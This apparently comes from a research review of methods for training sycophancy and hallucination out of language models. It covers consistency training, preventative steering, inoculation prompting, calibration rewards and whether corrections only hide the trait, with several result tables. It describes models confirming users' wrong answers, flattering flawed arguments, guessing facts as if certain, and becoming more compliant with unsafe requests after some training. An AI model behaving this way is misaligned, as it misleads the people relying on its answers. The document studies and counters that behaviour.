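Suppose 70% of the answers are "true" and every prediction was 60%. Then "true" earns log(0.7/0.6), or 0.15, and "false" earns log(0.3/0.4), or −0.29. The rest of the reward is for accurate predictions. Once the predictions account for some answers that merely follow the user, such answers are no longer more common than predicted. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that these answers then earn less than honest ones on average, if the group is large and the answers behave like those of rational respondents with shared beliefs.

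The baseline methods trained models on a plain prompt, while the truth serum method used a prompt that also asked for the prediction. The team tested every model on both prompts.

| Method | Answers changed, plain prompt | Answers changed, prediction prompt | Change in accuracy with no user opinion (plain / prediction) | Relative training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23–24% | 24–31% | | |
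| Synthetic counterexamples | 1% | 2% | +1 / +6 points | 1 |
| Pinpoint tuning | 3% | 19% | +2 / −15 points | 1 |
| SMART | 17% | 16% | −1 / +7 points | At least 10 |
| Reward for correct answers | 5% | 2% | 0 / +2 points | About 60 |
| Truth serum reward | 4% | 7% | −2 / 0 points | About 85 |

Counterexamples did at least as well as any other method and needed few resources. With 100 test questions and one training run per method, the differences between 1% and 5% are too small to rank the methods. Pinpoint tuning's failure on the second prompt is more substantial and suggests that the 32 heads learned something specific to the wording they were trained on. SMART may have done poorly partly because the team's reconstruction departs from the published method.

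The test of generalisation was narrow because it changed the prompt but not the kind of sycophancy. The truth serum reward also worked less well on four other small models. Only Phi-3 clearly improved on the true-or-false questions, under one of the two prompts, and the team had picked Phi-3's checkpoint by hand.

None of the five methods removes the data that made SmolLM3 sycophantic. In checkpoint tests by Yang and colleagues, SFT more than doubled how often the model gave in to pushback. Because the SFT data is open, researchers could retrain a sixth version without the highest-scoring SFT datasets and give it the same test to see how a data-level fix compares with the five methods.

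### Consistency training

A model that answers correctly when the user states no opinion can supply its own training data. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested two ways of doing this. In one, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model answers a plain question, then learns by supervised fine-tuning to give the same answer when the prompt also contains a remark such as "I like answer A".

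Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's internal state instead. It penalises

average of ‖activations on the biased prompt − original activations on the plain prompt‖²

over all layers and over the tokens at the end that both prompts share. To see whether this could work, the team copied activations from the plain prompt into Gemma 2 2B while it processed the biased one. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%.

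Irpan and colleagues compared both methods with two alternatives. One was DPO, with the answer to the plain prompt as the chosen response and the answer to the biased prompt as the rejected one. The other was SFT on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model. The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer that the user suggested.

| Model | Before | SFT on older model's answers | DPO | BCT | ACT |
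|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.8% | 72.0% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 70.3% | 71.9% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 64.0% | 66.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 73.0% | 72.5% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 81.4% | 73.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Behavioural training evidently depends on its data. BCT and SFT on the older answers use the same procedure, but SFT cut Gemini's accuracy on ordinary exam questions from 90.3% to 66.4%, while BCT left it at 89.1%. DPO was the best method for the smallest model but made Gemini considerably more sycophantic. Gemini already resisted most suggestions, so many of its DPO pairs may have contrasted two equally good answers and taught it incidental differences between them.

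In both training and testing, the user always suggested a wrong answer. A model could therefore do well by avoiding whatever the user suggests, and the test would not detect this. Consistency training also depends on the answer to the plain prompt being good. It can't correct a false statement that the model makes without the user suggesting it, so it is a poor remedy for most hallucinations.

### Steering during training

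Sometimes developers want to keep the data that causes the problem. For example, fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it more likely to invent things, but the model can't learn those facts if developers leave them out. Preventative steering is meant to let the model learn from such data without picking up the unwanted behaviour. Developers add a direction for that behaviour to the model's activations during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards.

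Suppose fitting the training answers requires activations four units further along the hallucination direction than the model normally produces. If steering adds those four units during training, the weights should change little in ways that produce the same shift. When steering stops, the activations should return roughly to where they began.

In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) taught Qwen2.5 7B Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training cutoff. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93% but also made it hallucinate more. Preventative steering brought hallucination back to its original level with 79% accuracy on the new facts. Steering the finished model while it answered also brought hallucination back to that level, but with only 37% accuracy. Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation to protect old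 facts and lost fewer new ones, but they measured forgetting rather than hallucination, so the results aren't comparable.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, had less success. They fine-tuned three models on data meant to induce sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the trait scores from 4–34% to 89–100%. At the strongest steering they tried, sycophancy scores were still 28–76% and hallucination scores 70–95%. The weaker result could be because they steered a single layer, while Chen and Arditi steered every layer, or because their data displayed the trait openly, while Chen and Arditi's consisted of true facts.

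Tang and colleagues also found side effects that did not show up on a general knowledge test, where scores varied by at most 2.1 points across steering strengths. In Qwen2.5 7B, hallucination steering cut the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark from 72.3% to 4.4%. Much of this drop probably reversed damage from the hallucination data, which had made the models far more compliant. Sycophancy steering had smaller and less consistent effects. It raised the larger Qwen model's compliance with unsafe requests from 42% to 59% on one benchmark, but results on another improved slightly. Each result comes from a single training run.

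### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting has the same goal but uses only text. Developers add an instruction to each training prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

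Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the idea on sycophancy. They trained Gemma 2B Instruct on conversations in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the assistant praises the user and confirms the answer. The user was always right in these conversations, but the model learned to confirm wrong answers too. Most training prompts that said the user was correct reduced this sycophancy, on the original task and on others. Most also slightly lowered accuracy on the original task.

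The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but mostly did not reduce false agreement, which fits the evidence that these are separate behaviours.

Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the prompt that most strongly brings out the behaviour before training. In the sycophancy test, this measure correlated moderately with a prompt's success (0.57). *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that in its experiments on harmful advice, inoculation prompts often failed to bring out the target behaviour at all, possibly because the models refused. Inoculation also carries a risk of misuse, since it made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more likely to misbehave when prompted to.

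### Rewards for calibration and abstention

One way to train against hallucination directly is to reward the model for admitting ignorance, which Shi and colleagues did with unanswerable maths problems. Gekhman and colleagues pursued a similar goal by editing the training data, changing the answers to unfamiliar questions to "I don't know". Both approaches made the models answer fewer questions correctly, but the two studies used different models, questions and training methods, so their results don't show which approach works better.

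A reward can also encourage calibration, which means that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the model gives a confidence c with each answer and earns

reward = correct − (c − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% earns 0.09 on average, while stating 90% earns −0.27. Guessing still pays slightly more than an abstention worth 0, so this reward wouldn't stop the model from guessing. It would discourage the model from presenting a guess as a fact.

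Calibration may also affect sycophancy. In one experiment, Mytsyk and colleagues rewarded the model only for accurately predicting other people's answers. The share of its own answers that changed with the user's opinion still fell by 13.6 percentage points, which their theory can't explain. When they rewarded only surprisingly common answers, the model ended up giving the same answer to nearly everything.

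### Does behavioural training only hide the tendency?

Critics of behavioural training argue that it changes what a model says but leaves the underlying tendency in place. The blog post *I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic* describes a test of this claim on Qwen3 8B. The model was first fine-tuned on 3,236 flattering answers that endorsed users' false claims, then corrected with DPO, which trained it to prefer honest answers to sycophantic ones.

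This comparison is useful because the original model never trained on the sycophantic examples, so it is what a perfect data fix would produce.

| Measure | Original model | After sycophantic SFT | After correction by DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall sycophancy | 25.6% | 46.7% | 26.8% |
| Correct answers dropped after a challenge | 26% | 60% | 26% |
| Flattery of flawed arguments | 3% | 39% | 4% |
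| Score of a sycophancy probe (0.5 is chance) | 0.611 | 0.815 | 0.677 |
| Training steps to become sycophantic again | More than 50 | | 5 |

The DPO correction nearly matched the data-level fix when judged only on behaviour. It generalised to arguments, although all its training examples were factual. The main exception was that the corrected model still accepted users' suggested answers more often than the original model did (44.7% against 39.3%).

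The last two rows suggest that some trace of the sycophancy remained in the corrected model. A simple classifier, or probe, trained on the sycophantic model's activations to predict whether the model was about to give a sycophantic answer, worked somewhat better on the corrected model than on the original. The corrected model also relearned sycophancy at least ten times faster.

The relearning result is striking, but the test reused the same sycophantic examples, so the corrected model may have relearned those answers quickly because it had already trained on them. New examples would make a better test. The difference in probe scores is modest, and the author acknowledges that a probe can detect information the model no longer uses. The experiment also covers only one model. DPO may leave more traces of sycophancy than other methods because it discourages large departures from the starting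 model, which here was the sycophantic one. The author reports that SimPO, which has no such constraint, changed the probe results dramatically and reduced sycophancy below its original level.

Internal measurements can also be hard to interpret. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B with BCT, its activations on biased and plain prompts moved further apart. ACT brought them closer together, yet the two methods reduced sycophancy about equally. A model can evidently stop following the user's suggestion even when the suggestion still affects its activations. Irpan and colleagues didn't test whether one of the two trained models would relearn sycophancy faster than the other.

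Behavioural tests can also miss sycophancy that remains after training. Yao and colleagues showed that a model may change its answers less often only because it is more confident in them, while a user's claim still shifts its preferences just as much. A fix that only raises confidence would appear to work on easy questions but fail on harder ones. Measuring how much a user's claim shifts the model's probabilities before and after training would reveal this.

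Other remedies suppress the tendency without removing it. Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, reduced sycophancy from 96% to 25% in their best case by adjusting activations while the model answered. The weights stayed the same, so the sycophancy would return as soon as the steering stopped. Inoculation does not always remove a trait either. Tan and colleagues found that some system prompts still brought out broad misbehaviour in inoculated models, including prompts that had not appeared in training and did not ask for it.

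### When the data is hard to fix

Changing the data has an advantage only if developers can find the right data to change. Filtering OLMo 3's preference pairs did little to reduce sycophantic agreement. Blank and colleagues suggest that sycophancy is a feature of the preference method itself, because as the number of training pairs increased, sycophancy grew in much the same way as the model's success at learning the preferences.

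However, the method can't be the whole cause. Filtering failed, but a broader change to the data, swapping the chosen and rejected labels, almost eliminated sycophantic agreement. Swapping every label is not a practical remedy, since it would also teach the model to prefer the weaker teacher's answers. Blank and colleagues instead suggest choosing teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, for example by having a judge select responses from a large pool of models.

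Changing the fine-tuning data cannot fix every cause of sycophancy and hallucination. Yao and colleagues found that base models already defer to claims in the prompt, so cleaner preference data would not remove that tendency. Kalai and colleagues showed that removing false statements from the pretraining text would not stop a model from guessing at facts the text leaves out. If "I don't know" earns the same reward as a wrong answer, better questions alone won't make abstaining worthwhile. In these cases developers have to train the behaviour directly or change the objective.

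Inoculation might help where the signal is spread across many examples, because developers don't have to identify them. Tan and colleagues saw early signs that it can block subliminal learning. For OLMo 3, Blank and colleagues' prompt about yielding to social pressure brought out far more sycophancy than the more obvious prompt, which asked for sycophancy by name, so by Wichers and colleagues' rule it should also inoculate better. But both inoculation papers used SFT, and most of OLMo 3's increase in sycophancy came from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses, so the method would first have to work with DPO.
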